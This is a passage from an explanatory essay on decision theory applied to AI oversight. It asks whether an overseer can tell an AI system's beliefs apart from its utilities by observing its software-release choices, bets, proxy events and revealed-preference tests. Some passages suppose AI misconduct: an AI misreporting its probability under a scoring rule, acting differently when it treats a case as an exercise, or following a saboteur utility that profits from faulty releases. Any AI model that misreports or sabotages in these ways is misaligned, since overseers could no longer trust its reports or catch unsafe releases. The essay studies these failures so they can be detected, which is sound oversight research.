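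Whitmeyer calls his own version of this result "the irrelevance of the prior". The fault finder that leaves the overseer indifferent catches half of all faults, and it leaves this AI system indifferent too. Finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault to 1/9 for the overseer and to 1/3 for the AI system, which are the points where each switches. The likelihood ratio is one-half for both. Whitmeyer shows that, when regions are described by likelihood ratios in this way, finitely many rankings and utility differences determine what every experiment is worth to an agent, even if the observer does not know its prior. The observer can therefore predict which inspections the agent would want without knowing its prior, but for the same reason, the agent's wanting them is no evidence of what that prior is.

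### Savage's assumption and Aumann's objection

Savage's theorem, which derives a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices, doesn't contradict this because it concerns bets. A bet can attach the same prize to different states, whereas a faulty release can happen only if the software is faulty. As with the bet on a coin, choices among bets reveal which state the agent thinks is more likely only if its utility for prizes is *state-independent*, meaning that a prize is worth as much to it in one state as in the other.

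Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why Savage's axioms do not guarantee that an agent's choices reveal its prior. Suppose that a prior p and a state-independent utility u explain all of an agent's bets. Take any other prior q that gives every state some probability, and multiply the utility of every prize in state s by p(s)/q(s). The new prior and utility explain the same bets, because the product of probability and utility is unchanged for every prize in every state. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, and to choose which event to bet on regardless of the size of the prize. An agent for whom every prize is worth twice as much when the software is safe can meet both requirements. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only among explanations in which utility is state-independent, and the agent's choices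 do not show that the right explanation is one of those.

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), and the best-known example comes from their correspondence. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) gives a modified version, in which a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and his wife does not know whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If it would then be worth three times as much to her, her indifference implies that she thinks his chance of recovering is 75 per cent.

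Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas suggests that this was easier then because early decision theorists were not trying to measure people's actual beliefs. They wanted to predict choices and give probability a sound definition, and the state-independent explanation was enough for both. When applied researchers later began to measure beliefs, they used the same probabilities as if they were correct.

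Replacing money with a more neutral prize may not solve the problem. The statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane gave a reason in 1990, with an example about currencies that Baccelli retells. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if the software is safe and winning 100 dollars if it is faulty. If a dollar has the same value to the agent in both states, the agent gives each state a probability of one-half. Now suppose that a dollar will buy one euro if the software is safe but only half a euro if it is faulty. The agent is then also indifferent between 100 euros if the software is safe and 50 euros if it is faulty. If the euro is the currency with constant value, and twice as many euros are worth twice as much, the agent's probability of a fault must be two-thirds.

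The agent's choices are the same in both calculations. The dollar and the euro cannot both have constant value, and the bets do not show which one does, if either. An overseer who offers an AI system a prize for betting correctly on whether the software is safe has the same problem. The overseer must assume that the prize is worth as much to the system when the software is faulty as when it is safe, and cannot check this by offering more bets of the same kind.

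### When the difference matters

The overseer and the AI system with a prior of 0.5 and a loss of 2 will start to act differently as soon as one factor in the product changes without the other. A behaviourist about beliefs might say that two agents who act alike after every result do not differ in any way that matters. This is reasonable as long as the payoffs stay the same and the agents learn only from inspections that they interpret in the same way.

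Some changes in the stakes can separate the overseer from the AI system. If a faulty release becomes half as bad for both, their products remain proportional and they still make the same decisions. But suppose a regulator fines each of them 4 whenever faulty software goes out. The total loss from a faulty release is then 12 for the overseer and 6 for the AI system. After a clear reading from A, the overseer would still release, because the plan of releasing on "clear" gives it an expected utility of 0.072. The AI system would now hold, because the same plan gives it −0.36. The AI system thinks a fault is more likely than the overseer does, so the same fine lowers its expected utility more.

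Base rates can change in two ways as well. If both agents see evidence that halves the odds of a fault, each multiplies their own odds by one-half, and their choices still match. But suppose the software now comes from a new supplier, and both adopt the supplier's known fault rate of 5 per cent as their prior. After a warning from A, both put the probability of a fault at 0.28. Although they now agree about the facts, the overseer would hold the software, because they release only below 1/9, while the AI system releases it, because its cut-off is 1/3.

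The difference also matters if the overseer takes the system's probabilities as advice. After a clear reading from A, the overseer and the system would each release the software if deciding alone. But if the system reports its probability of 0.23 and the overseer applies their own utility to it, the overseer will hold the software back.

Attempts to correct the system can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the developers notice that its prior of 0.5 is too high and train it to start from 0.2, like the overseer, but don't change its utility. Before the correction, the system always made the same decision as the overseer, because its higher prior made up for the smaller penalty its utility gives a faulty release. After the correction, releasing without inspection has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for the system, so it releases untested software, which is an expected loss of 0.8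 by the overseer's utility.

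## What further evidence separates beliefs from utility?

The new supplier exposed the difference between the overseer and the AI system because both replaced their priors with the same known fault rate, so only their utilities could differ. An overseer can create this situation on purpose, and economists have proposed several other ways to get evidence that ordinary choices do not provide. All of them rely on assumptions about the agent that an AI system could violate.

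### Give both agents the same base rate

Let p be an agent's prior for a fault, G its gain from a safe release and L its loss from a faulty one. After a result with likelihood ratio r, it should release as long as r × p/(1 − p) × L is less than G. Its switching ratio is therefore

t = (1 − p)G / (pL).

The value of t is 0.5 both for the overseer and for the AI system that has a prior of 0.5 and loses only 2 from a faulty release. So t alone gives one equation with two unknowns, the prior and the ratio of L to G.

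The overseer can get a second equation from a case where they already know the system's probability. They could collect 1,000 pieces of software, 200 of them faulty, tell the system this and draw one piece at random. They would then show the system inspection results of different strengths to find where it stops releasing the software.

| Switching ratio | Overseer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, own prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
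| Drawn software, base rate 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Drawn software, base rate 0.05 | 2.375 | 9.5 |

At a base rate of 0.2, the overseer holds after a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but the AI system does not. The system's switching ratio at that base rate is 2, so 0.8G/0.2L = 2, which means its utility function makes L twice G. Its switching ratio for the original software is 0.5. With L twice G, this gives (1 − p)/2p = 0.5, so its prior p is 0.5.

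Dividing one equation by the other gives the prior. The system's prior odds of a fault are the base-rate odds multiplied by the switching ratio at the base rate and divided by the switching ratio for the original software, or 1/4 × 2/0.5 = 1. The overseer doesn't need exact switching points. If they know only that the first ratio is between 1.6 and 2.4 and the second is between 0.4 and 0.6, the prior probability of a fault must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

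The method works only if the system adopts the stated rate as its own probability. A system that ignored the rate would have the same switching ratio of 0.5 in both cases. The overseer would then calculate a prior of 0.2 and a loss of 8, and conclude that the system shared both their beliefs and their utility. Any system that ignores the stated rate will appear to have a prior equal to it, so an overseer's own prior is a bad choice of rate if they use only one.

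Testing at a second base rate reveals this mistake. Lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.05 should multiply the switching ratio by 4.75, as it does in the table, but the ratio won't change if the system ignores stated rates. The test would still miss a system that always suspected the overseer of understating the risk and doubled the stated odds. Its switching ratios would be 1 and 4.75, which are in the right proportion, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that it had a prior of one-third and a loss of 4.

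The system's utility must also be the same in both cases. If the system treated the drawn software as an exercise and lost only 1 from a faulty release there, its switching ratio at the 0.2 base rate would be 4, and its prior for the original software would seem to be 0.67.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, considered what an agent would choose under given probabilities and used these hypothetical preferences to derive probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that their system depends on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique prior. For the same reason, an overseer who gets different priors from two base rates should trust neither prior.

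### Count how often the system releases

Even when two agents act alike after every result, they can disagree about how often each result will occur. The overseer expects inspection A to give a clear reading 77.4 per cent of the time, while the AI system expects one 58.5 per cent of the time. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, separates beliefs from utility using *random choices*, meaning how often an agent takes each action over many cases. If the observer knows the probability of each result in each state, choices under one source of information are enough. If not, the observer needs choices under two sources, one strictly more informative than the other.

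Suppose the overseer knows how reliable A is and sees that the system releases software only after a clear reading. A system with prior p assigns a clear reading a probability of 0.9(1 − p) + 0.27p, or 0.9 − 0.63p. If the system released 58.5 per cent of the software, the overseer would correctly infer a prior of 0.5.

But the number of clear readings A gives depends on how much of the software is actually faulty, not on the system's prior. If one-fifth is faulty, A clears 77.4 per cent of the software, and the system releases the same share. The calculation then gives a prior of 0.2. With a switching ratio of 0.5, that implies a loss of 8, so the overseer would again wrongly conclude that the system shares their beliefs and utility.

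Using two sources of information does not solve this problem. Suppose the overseer observes the system's choices without an inspection and with A, and varies the stakes to learn as much as possible from each choice. Two explanations fit everything the system does:

| Assumed loss from a faulty release | Probability of a fault, no inspection | After "clear" | After "warning" | Average over results, with 77.4% clear |
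|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

A Bayesian's average posterior must equal its prior, which is true only in the second row. The overseer would therefore choose the second explanation, even though the first is correct. If they could use the 58.5 per cent that the system expects, the average in the first row would be 0.50 and they would choose correctly.

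So the method needs the agent's prior to match the real frequency of results. Tsakas explains that Lu uses the observed frequency of choices to approximate the probabilities an agent gives to the signals. In a supplement to an earlier paper, Lu (2016) starts with entirely subjective beliefs and requires them to match the observed frequency of states only in a separate "calibrated" version. An overseer who assumed calibration would be assuming what they want to find out about the system's prior.

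The method is more useful for finding the utility of an agent whose beliefs are already known to be accurate. Lu suggests using it to look for bias in hiring, lending and medical advice, where an experienced person may well know the base rates. An AI system that had received feedback on thousands of releases from one supplier might be in a similar position. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows that an observer who also sees which state occurred each time can separate what the agent knew from how the world behaves, but its model assumes state-independent utility.

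UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a summary of a talk by Lu, lists two assumptions: the agent is Bayesian, and signals affect its beliefs but not its tastes. A warning that vividly described the harm to users might change both its beliefs and its tastes. Language models also usually sample their answers at random, so a system could release on one run and hold on the next given the same evidence. An observer who saw only how often the system made each choice could mistake this noise for information. Running the system a thousand times on one inspection result would not help, because the method needs a thousand independent results.

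### Ask about an event the system has no stake in

To avoid asking the agent to bet on the state itself, Tsakas adds a second event, called a *proxy*, that is related to the state but that the agent does not care about once the state is settled. In the release decision, the overseer could toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, run an automatic repair tool on the software. The overseer would tell the system about the coin and the tool but not how the coin landed. The system may care a great deal whether the software is faulty, but presumably doesn't care whether safe software was repaired or was safe all along.

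The overseer first finds out how probable the system thinks it is that the tool ran, given that the software is safe. They offer the system two prospects that pay nothing if the software is faulty. If it is safe, one pays a prize if the tool ran, and the other pays the same prize with a stated chance. The chance that makes the system indifferent between the two is the probability it assigns to the tool having run, given safe software. The prize's value when the software is safe doesn't affect the result, because both prospects pay only then. A similar pair that pays only if the software is faulty gives the probability that the tool ran, given faulty software.

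Suppose the AI system has a prior of 0.5 and thinks the tool repairs half of all faults. It should be indifferent at 0.6 if the software is safe and at one-third if it is faulty. From these two numbers and the fair coin, the overseer can work out the rest:

1. Let x be the system's overall probability that the software is safe, allowing for a possible repair. Its two conditional probabilities must average to the coin's 0.5, so 0.6x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.5 and x = 0.625.
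2. The system's probability that the software is safe and the tool did not run is 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25.
3. Its probability that the tool did not run is 0.5, so its probability that the software is safe if nobody repaired it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

The last number is the prior the overseer wanted. The overseer can also combine it with the switching ratio of 0.5 to infer that the system loses twice as much from a faulty release as it gains from a safe one.

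Tsakas's own example again involves the paralysed man and his wife. He has a 50 per cent chance of having received a new drug in a clinical trial. She thinks the chance that he got it is 80 per cent if he recovers and 40 per cent if he does not, which implies that she gives him only a 10 per cent chance of recovery without the drug. Her indifference about the insurance had suggested 90 per cent. The two figures are compatible only if money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he does not. The example is extreme, but it shows that the probability inferred from a person's bet can be very different from the one they believe.

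Rewarding the agent for accuracy would not avoid the problem. The usual method is a quadratic scoring rule, which gives a fixed reward minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. Tsakas shows that even a risk-neutral agent will misreport under this rule if the reward is worth more to it in one state than in the other. If the reward were worth three times as much to the AI system when the software was safe, it would do best to report a 0.25 probability of a fault, although its prior is 0.5.

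Tsakas sets four conditions for a proxy:

- The agent has no stake in the proxy once the state is given.
- Some event leaves the agent with its original belief. Here that event is that the tool did not run.
- The agent accepts the announced probability of the proxy.
- The proxy and the state are related closely enough. With two states, this just means that the two conditional probabilities must differ.

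Only the fourth condition can be tested from the agent's choices, and only if the first is assumed to hold. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about another variable.

An AI system could fail any of the first three conditions. Training that rewarded it for leaving code alone might give it a preference about whether the repair tool ran. It might also take the overseer's decision to use the tool as a hint that the software is faulty, and then its belief when the tool did not run would no longer be its original prior.

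Distrust of the coin would do more damage. Suppose the system secretly believed that the tool had a 0.6 chance of running. Its conditional probabilities would then be 0.69 and 0.43, and the same three steps would give a prior for a fault of 0.83 instead of 0.5. A tool that repairs every fault would give 0.67. The two tools should give the same prior, so the overseer could tell from the mismatch that something was wrong. Small errors matter even without distrust. If the system gave 0.58 instead of 0.6 in the original exercise, its prior would appear to be 0.43 instead of 0.5.

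The choice of proxy matters too. In another of Tsakas's examples, the wife hears a favourable prediction from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. An overseer could copy this by showing the AI system a "clear" reading from either inspection A or a machine that prints "clear" half the time. But if a fair coin chose the source, the reading is evidence about where it came from. The overseer would think it 61 per cent likely that the reading came from A, and the system would think it 54 per cent likely, because they disagree about how often A gives clear readings. The example works only if the agent still thinks the two sources equally likely after hearing the prediction. The repair tool avoids this problem because the system sees no result.

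The proxy method needs little data compared with Lu's method. With two states, two conditional probabilities are enough, and the software can be a one-off case. However, the overseer must eventually learn whether the software was faulty in order to settle the bets. An earlier version, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), adds that the method can also handle an agent that does not follow Bayes' rule if further data show how it updates.

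### Offer very large payments

Before Tsakas, the only mechanisms for eliciting beliefs under state-dependent utility came from Karni (1999), *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, and a paper by Jaffray and Karni from the same year. Tsakas describes two approaches, one of which assumes that utility is bounded in each state and approximates the agent's beliefs with increasingly large payments.

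Very large bets could help separate the system's beliefs from its utility. Suppose the system already receives a hidden payment whenever the software is safe. A small prize might then be worth less to it when the software is safe than when it is unsafe. A bet between an enormous loss and an enormous gain would cover nearly the whole range of the system's utility in either case, so the hidden payment would hardly matter. But this requires the whole range to be equally large in both cases, which the overseer could not verify from further bets.

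The other approach assumes that the state matters to the agent only through hidden payments of this kind. It first measures these payments and then uses standard methods to elicit the beliefs. Tsakas objects that many preferences about states are not payments at all. He also notes that very large incentives either cost too much or have to be hypothetical, which Karni acknowledged. With an AI system they would almost certainly be hypothetical. An overseer could promise the system a billion points, but wouldn't know whether it values points or would believe the promise.

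### Bet against the system

The overseer could also take the other side of the bet. Suppose they offer to pay the AI system 1 if the software is faulty, in return for 0.5 if it is safe. With a prior of 0.2 that the software is faulty, the overseer expects to gain 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The system, with a prior of 0.5, expects to gain 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it accepts.

Suppose the overseer and the system both value the payments in proportion to their size and equally in the two states. Then the overseer gains only if the probability of a fault is below one-third, and the system gains only if that probability is above one-third. No single probability could make both of them want the bet, so their beliefs must differ.

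Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this idea into a general test of whether some shared belief would make everyone prefer the trade. The test requires the parties' utilities but not their actual beliefs. In one of their examples, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third, but no shared probability could make both want to bet.

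In another example, Agnes thinks her start-up idea has a 90 per cent chance of success, while Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30 per cent. He agrees to provide the $1 million she needs in return for half the profit. Their beliefs are further apart than Ann's and Bill's, but the deal does not prove that their beliefs differ. Agnes wants to share the risk and Barry doesn't mind taking it, so they would make the same deal even if they agreed on the chance of success, for a range of probabilities.

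An AI system could also accept a bet as insurance. Suppose it shares the overseer's prior of 0.2, but payments are worth four times as much to it when the software is faulty. It would accept the overseer's bet, because 0.2 × 4 × 1 is more than 0.8 × 0.5. Both sides would want this bet at any shared probability between one-ninth and one-third, so the AI's acceptance would not be evidence that their beliefs differ.

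The test therefore depends on knowing the utilities. Gilboa and colleagues argue that these are observable in many applications, and imagine investment funds that must justify their trades using a utility function fixed in advance. An overseer has no such declaration from an AI system, or at least no reliable one. The overseer also can't infer the utilities from the trades alone. In a third example, Alice and Bob swap an apple for a banana because they like different fruit. The equations are the same as for the bet on oil, with the two fruits in place of the two states, so the same numbers can represent either tastes or beliefs.

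Even when the utilities are known, one accepted bet only sets a limit on the system's probability. Accepting the overseer's first bet shows that the system's probability of a fault is above one-third. If the system would also risk losing 0.9 if the software is safe, but not 1.1, its probability must be between about 0.47 and 0.52.

The overseer must still find out whether the difference in beliefs comes from different priors or different information. Gilboa and colleagues allow for both explanations. The system may have accepted the bet because it had seen a failed test that the overseer had not. To check, the overseer could give a fresh copy of the system exactly the evidence the overseer has and offer it the bet again. If both still want to bet, and they agree about what the evidence means, a difference in priors is the better explanation.

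### Can choices alone settle what a system believes?

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes an expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election but thinks the result would be a disaster. She would care so little about money if the candidate won that she won't bet on it, so anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it wrong. An AI system could likewise believe that the software is probably faulty but refuse to bet on a fault, because it would have no use for the prize if the software were faulty.

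Some kinds of state-dependent utility can be detected from choices. Suppose a prize of x is worth x to the AI system if the software is safe but only √x if it is faulty. The system must choose between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the software is faulty, and the second wins if the software is safe and a one-in-five draw succeeds. With its prior of 0.5, the system gives the first bet a 0.5 probability of winning and the second 0.1. For a prize of 100, it picks the less probable bet, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9, it picks the more probable one, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. Baccelli uses the same numbers for a man who would become more cautious if his wife died. An overseer can look for reversals like this by repeating a bet at several stakes.

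If every prize were simply worth twice as much in one state, there would be no reversal. Baccelli therefore argues that any complete solution must extend preferences beyond choices to include, for example, what the agent would prefer under probabilities it does not hold. This seems true of the methods above. The overseer can observe what the system does with software drawn from the 1,000 pieces, but cannot prove from those choices that the system believed the stated base rate. The proxy method likewise depends on whether the system believes the coin is fair.

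In his later paper on state-dependent utility, Baccelli identifies two exceptions. One covers agents that do not maximise expected utility, such as an agent that has several priors and judges each option by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility. In a working paper, Mononen also finds that one can often identify both beliefs and utilities uniquely when agents don't maximise expected utility. But Baccelli warns that the "beliefs" recovered from such agents may partly reflect their attitude to uncertainty. This exception also doesn't help if the AI system maximises expected utility.

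The other exception is agents that can influence the state. Suppose the AI system can debug the software before anyone checks it, reducing the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.25. It debugs when its bet pays if the software is safe, and does not when its bet pays if the software is faulty. The overseer can no longer explain these choices with a prior of 0.2 for a fault. To explain the choices without debugging, the overseer would have to multiply the system's utility by 2.5 when the software is faulty and by 0.625 when it is safe. With debugging, the same multipliers would require probabilities of 0.25/2.5 = 0.1 for faulty and 0.75/0.625 = 1.2 for safe, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

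Baccelli proves that a unique explanation exists if the agent's influence on the states is varied enough. He assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on which option the agent chose, and that the agent is either not averse to exerting influence or always equally averse to it. A coding agent can often repair the software it is judging, so the overseer may already have data on choices that influence the state. But an agent trained to keep its edits small might leave a fault alone even when it had a bet on the software being safe. The overseer could then wrongly conclude that the agent did not expect debugging to help.

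## How can a finite record of choices be tested?

The methods in the last section mostly start from exact quantities, such as the strength of evidence at which a system switches from holding to releasing, but an overseer usually has only a list of decisions. For such lists, Andrews recommends "if and only if" results called *revealed-preference characterisations*. Each gives conditions that a list meets exactly when some beliefs and utility rationalise it, meaning that they make every choice on the list optimal. Andrews points out that once a list meets all the conditions, no further test of the same data could reject it as irrational. The right conditions depend on what the overseer can observe.

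### When the overseer cannot see the evidence

Suppose the AI system inspects software in its own way, and the overseer does not know what it sees. For 1,000 pieces of software, the overseer records whether the system released each one and later finds out whether it was faulty. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin published the condition for such records in 2015. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, call it "no improving action switches". If P(a, s) is the share of cases in which the state was s and the agent took action a, then for every action a and every alternative b,

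Σₛ P(a, s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(a, s) × u(b, s).

In other words, the agent could not have done better by taking b every time it took a. The table applies this condition to two records, using the overseer's utilities of +1 for a safe release and −8 for a faulty one.

| | Record that passes | Record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Released: safe / faulty | 720 / 54 | 640 / 100 |
| Held: safe / faulty | 80 / 146 | 160 / 100 |
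| Total utility of the releases | +288 | −160 |
| Total utility if it had released what it held | −1,088 | −640 |

In the second record, the system would have done better to hold everything, so whatever evidence it had, it was not using that evidence to maximise the overseer's utility.

If the overseer doesn't know the system's utility, it can use the same inequalities to find which utilities fit the record. With a gain of 1 from a safe release, the second record fits any loss from a faulty release between 1.6 and 6.4. But suppose a system released 400 safe and 150 faulty pieces, and held 400 safe and 50 faulty ones. Its releases require a loss of at most 2.7 and its holds require a loss of at least 8, so no loss fits both. The record would fit a saboteur that gained 5 from each faulty release and lost 1 from each safe one.

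The condition allows for any source of information, but it assumes the system's prior equals the observed frequency of faults. If the prior differs, the condition can give the wrong utility, as Lu's method can.

The overseer may never learn which pieces of software were faulty. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) shows what an observer who knows the agent's utility can infer from the frequency of each action alone. Suppose a system with the overseer's utility releases 77.4 per cent of software. The probability of a fault must average at most 1/9 among the pieces it releases and at least 1/9 among those it holds. Its prior probability of a fault could then be anything from 0.025 to 0.31. If the observer doesn't know the utility, every record passes, because the system might be indifferent between its actions.

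### When information is costly

A system may also choose how carefully to inspect. In 2015, Caplin and Mark Dean found the extra condition that its choices must meet if inspection lowers its utility by an amount the observer cannot see. The condition, which they call "no improving attention cycles", is that the system could not have raised its total utility across several decisions by using the information from one decision in another.

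Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) write the condition as a sum. Let Jₖ(αⱼ) be the expected utility, before any inspection costs, of using the information from decision j in decision k and then acting as well as possible. For every cycle of decisions 1 to m,

J₁(α₁) + J₂(α₂) + … + Jₘ(αₘ) ≥ J₁(α₂) + J₂(α₃) + … + Jₘ(α₁).

Suppose the system handles minor updates, with the usual payoffs of +1 and −8, and major updates, with payoffs of +10 and −80. A fifth of each are faulty. Out of 1,000 updates, it releases 640 safe and 60 faulty ones after a quick inspection, and 720 safe and 54 faulty ones after a thorough inspection.

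| Utility per 1,000 updates of each size | Thorough on major, quick on minor | Thorough on minor, quick on major |
|---|---|---|
| Minor updates | 160 | 288 |
| Major updates | 2,880 | 1,600 |
| Total | 3,040 | 1,888 |
| Total after swapping the inspections | 1,888 | 3,040 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

A system that inspected minor updates thoroughly and major updates quickly was wasting its thorough inspections, since swapping the two would not change the total cost. No inspection cost explains both choices, because the choice on minor updates implies that a thorough inspection costs at most 128 more than a quick one, and the choice on major updates implies at least 1,280 more. For the system that passes, any extra cost between 128 and 1,280 fits.

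The verdict depends on knowing the relative stakes. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also give a more general condition in which each decision has its own unknown weight. The failing record meets this condition if the system gives minor updates, relative to major ones, at least ten times the weight implied by the payoffs.

Assumptions about information also affect how much an observer can infer about utility from a record. In an example by Caplin and colleagues, an agent bets on which of two equally likely states is true. A winning bet is worth 1 and a losing bet 0. In a second decision, the agent can also take a sure prize of unknown value, and it does so half the time. When it takes the prize, the better bet would have won 60 per cent of the time, so the prize is worth at least 0.6. When it bets on the second state, it wins 80 per cent of the time, so the prize is worth at most 0.8.

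If information can have any cost, the observer learns only that range. If the agent chooses freely from a fixed set of information sources, the prize must be worth at least 0.7. If the agent has the same information in both decisions, the prize must be worth exactly 0.8.

### One test for two agents

When the overseer supplies the inspections and knows how reliable they are, they can test whether one explanation fits both the AI system's choices and their own. Since an agent's choices depend only on the product of its prior and its utility, let w(a, s) = μ(s) × u(a, s). If an agent takes action a after result x, then for every alternative b,

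Σₛ P(x | s) × [w(a, s) − w(b, s)] ≥ 0.

The overseer knows the probabilities P(x | s), so each inequality is linear in the unknown numbers w. A *linear programme*, a standard calculation that finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, can therefore check whether a single w fits both records.

In the release decision, holding is worth zero, which leaves two unknowns. The first, g, is the prior for safe times the gain from a safe release, and the second, h, is the prior for faulty times the loss from a faulty release. The table shows choices by the overseer and two AI systems. Both systems have a prior of 0.5, but one loses 2 from a faulty release and the other, like the overseer, loses 8.

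| Agent | Evidence | Action | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | "Clear" from the noisy copy of A | Release | 0.82g − 0.316h ≥ 0 |
| Overseer | "Clear" from C | Hold | g − 0.6h ≤ 0 |
| AI system with a loss of 2 | "Clear" from A | Release | 0.9g − 0.27h ≥ 0 |
| AI system with a loss of 2 | None | Hold | g − h ≤ 0 |
| AI system with a loss of 8 | "Clear" from A | Hold | 0.9g − 0.27h ≤ 0 |

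The two agents' choices need not involve the same inspections. Setting g and h to zero satisfies every inequality, because an agent that cares about nothing could choose any action. To rule this out, the overseer can limit g and h to between −1 and 1 and use the programme to find the largest margin by which every chosen action could beat its alternative. For the overseer and the system with a loss of 2, the largest margin is about 0.097, at g = 0.50 and h = 1, so they pass. An agent that really was indifferent at some point would have a margin of zero and fail, so the overseer should avoid evidence that leaves either agent close to indifferent.

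The system with a loss of 8 fails when paired with the overseer. The overseer's release requires g to be at least 0.385h, and the system's hold requires g to be at most 0.3h. Both can be true only if h is zero or negative, and the overseer's own two choices rule out a negative h, so h must be zero. Each record passes by itself, so the failure comes from combining them. If the system's record had failed by itself, the joint failure would not have shown that the system differed from the overseer.

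A joint failure still doesn't show which difference caused it. The system might have the overseer's prior and utility but believe that half of all faulty software gets past A. For the system, a clear reading would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which is above the switching ratio of 0.5, so the system would hold.

A pass also doesn't prove that the two agents have equal priors. The system that passed has a prior of 0.5, and the overseer has a prior of 0.2. A pass doesn't even prove that they have the same w. The system's two choices would fit any switching ratio from 0.3 to 1, while the overseer's ratio must be between 0.385 and 0.6.

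To test for equal priors, the overseer can add choices about software drawn from a batch with a known fault rate. Suppose the system with a loss of 2 releases a piece from a batch with a fault rate of 0.2 after a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If it accepts the stated rate, its loss must be at most 2.67 times its gain. It also holds the original software after a clear reading from C. With a prior of 0.2 for that software, its loss would have to be at least 6.67 times its gain, which contradicts the first limit. The inequalities are linear in the utility once the prior is fixed, so the overseer can run the programme again for other priors. In this example, only priors of at least 0.385 fit the choices.

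### Why choices between inspections are harder

An agent that chooses inspection P over inspection Q expects at least as much utility with P as with Q. This inequality is not linear in w, because the best action after each result depends on w. For example, one inspection might reveal the truth half the time and otherwise report nothing, while another always gives a reading and is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent with g = 1 and h = 0.25 prefers the first inspection, and so does an agent with g = 0.25 and h = 1. But an agent halfway between them, with g and h both 0.625, prefers the second. In a linear programme, any average of two solutions is also a solution, so no linear programme can describe the set of agents that prefer the first inspection.

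The overseer could instead consider each *plan* the system might have had, where a plan assigns an action to each possible result of the chosen inspection. For a given plan, the inequalities are linear. However, an inspection with two results and two actions has four plans, so a record of 20 such choices has about a trillion combinations of plans. Search methods can rule out many of them at once, but it is simpler to ask the system to commit to a plan when it picks an inspection, because the overseer then needs only one linear programme.

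*Revealed Convex Preference* tests a finite list of strict preferences between experiments, with the prior fixed, and needs no record of plans or actions. The test checks whether the preferences could belong to an agent that never prefers a garbled version of an experiment to the original and whose preferences are *convex*, meaning that a random mixture of two experiments is never worse than both. In the release decision, the two experiments could be a certificate for half of all safe software and a fault finder that catches half of all faults. This agent could not strictly prefer each of them to a coin toss between the two.

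The paper proves that a record passes exactly when the agent could be judging each experiment by its lowest value across a finite list of decision problems. An agent with a single decision problem is a special case, so the test is more lenient than the overseer may want. Suppose a system with a prior of 0.2 does not know whether a faulty release will cost 8 or 1:

| Value of information | Loss of 8 | Loss of 1 | Lower value |
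|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault finder | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the system judges each option by its lower value, it strictly prefers the coin toss to either inspection. This record passes the test, although no single w would explain it.

The paper's test is quick to run. The overseer collects every experiment that the agent preferred to something else, then looks for one that is safe to remove. An experiment is safe to remove if no mixture of the experiments still in the collection is a garbling of anything the agent rejected in favour of that experiment. The overseer removes it and repeats the check on the rest. The record passes if the overseer can remove every experiment this way, and fails if some remain but none is safe to remove.

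### How badly does a record fail?

A system that contradicts itself once by a small amount fails an exact test, and so does one that chooses at random. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews therefore gives each of three tests a score that is zero for a coherent record and rises with the size of the violation. The tests cover stated probabilities, choices under a budget, and beliefs and utility together.

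The test for stated probabilities uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone who accepts them. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.2 that the software is faulty and 0.7 that it is safe. Someone could buy a bet on each from the system for 0.9 in total and always collect 1. The score is the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.05 here.

According to Afriat's theorem, an older result, some utility function explains an agent's choices under a budget exactly when the choices contain no cycle of a certain kind. In such a cycle, the agent picks one bundle of goods over another, directly or through a chain of other choices, and then picks the second when the first would have cost less. Andrews's score depends on how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove these cycles.

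The joint test is closest to what the overseer needs. It uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) about an agent that buys claims on different states. Each claim pays 1 in its own state and nothing otherwise. Suppose an AI system faces two sets of prices:

| | Price of a "safe" claim | Price of a "faulty" claim | "Safe" claims bought | "Faulty" claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
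| Round 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 80 |
| Round 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 120 | 150 |

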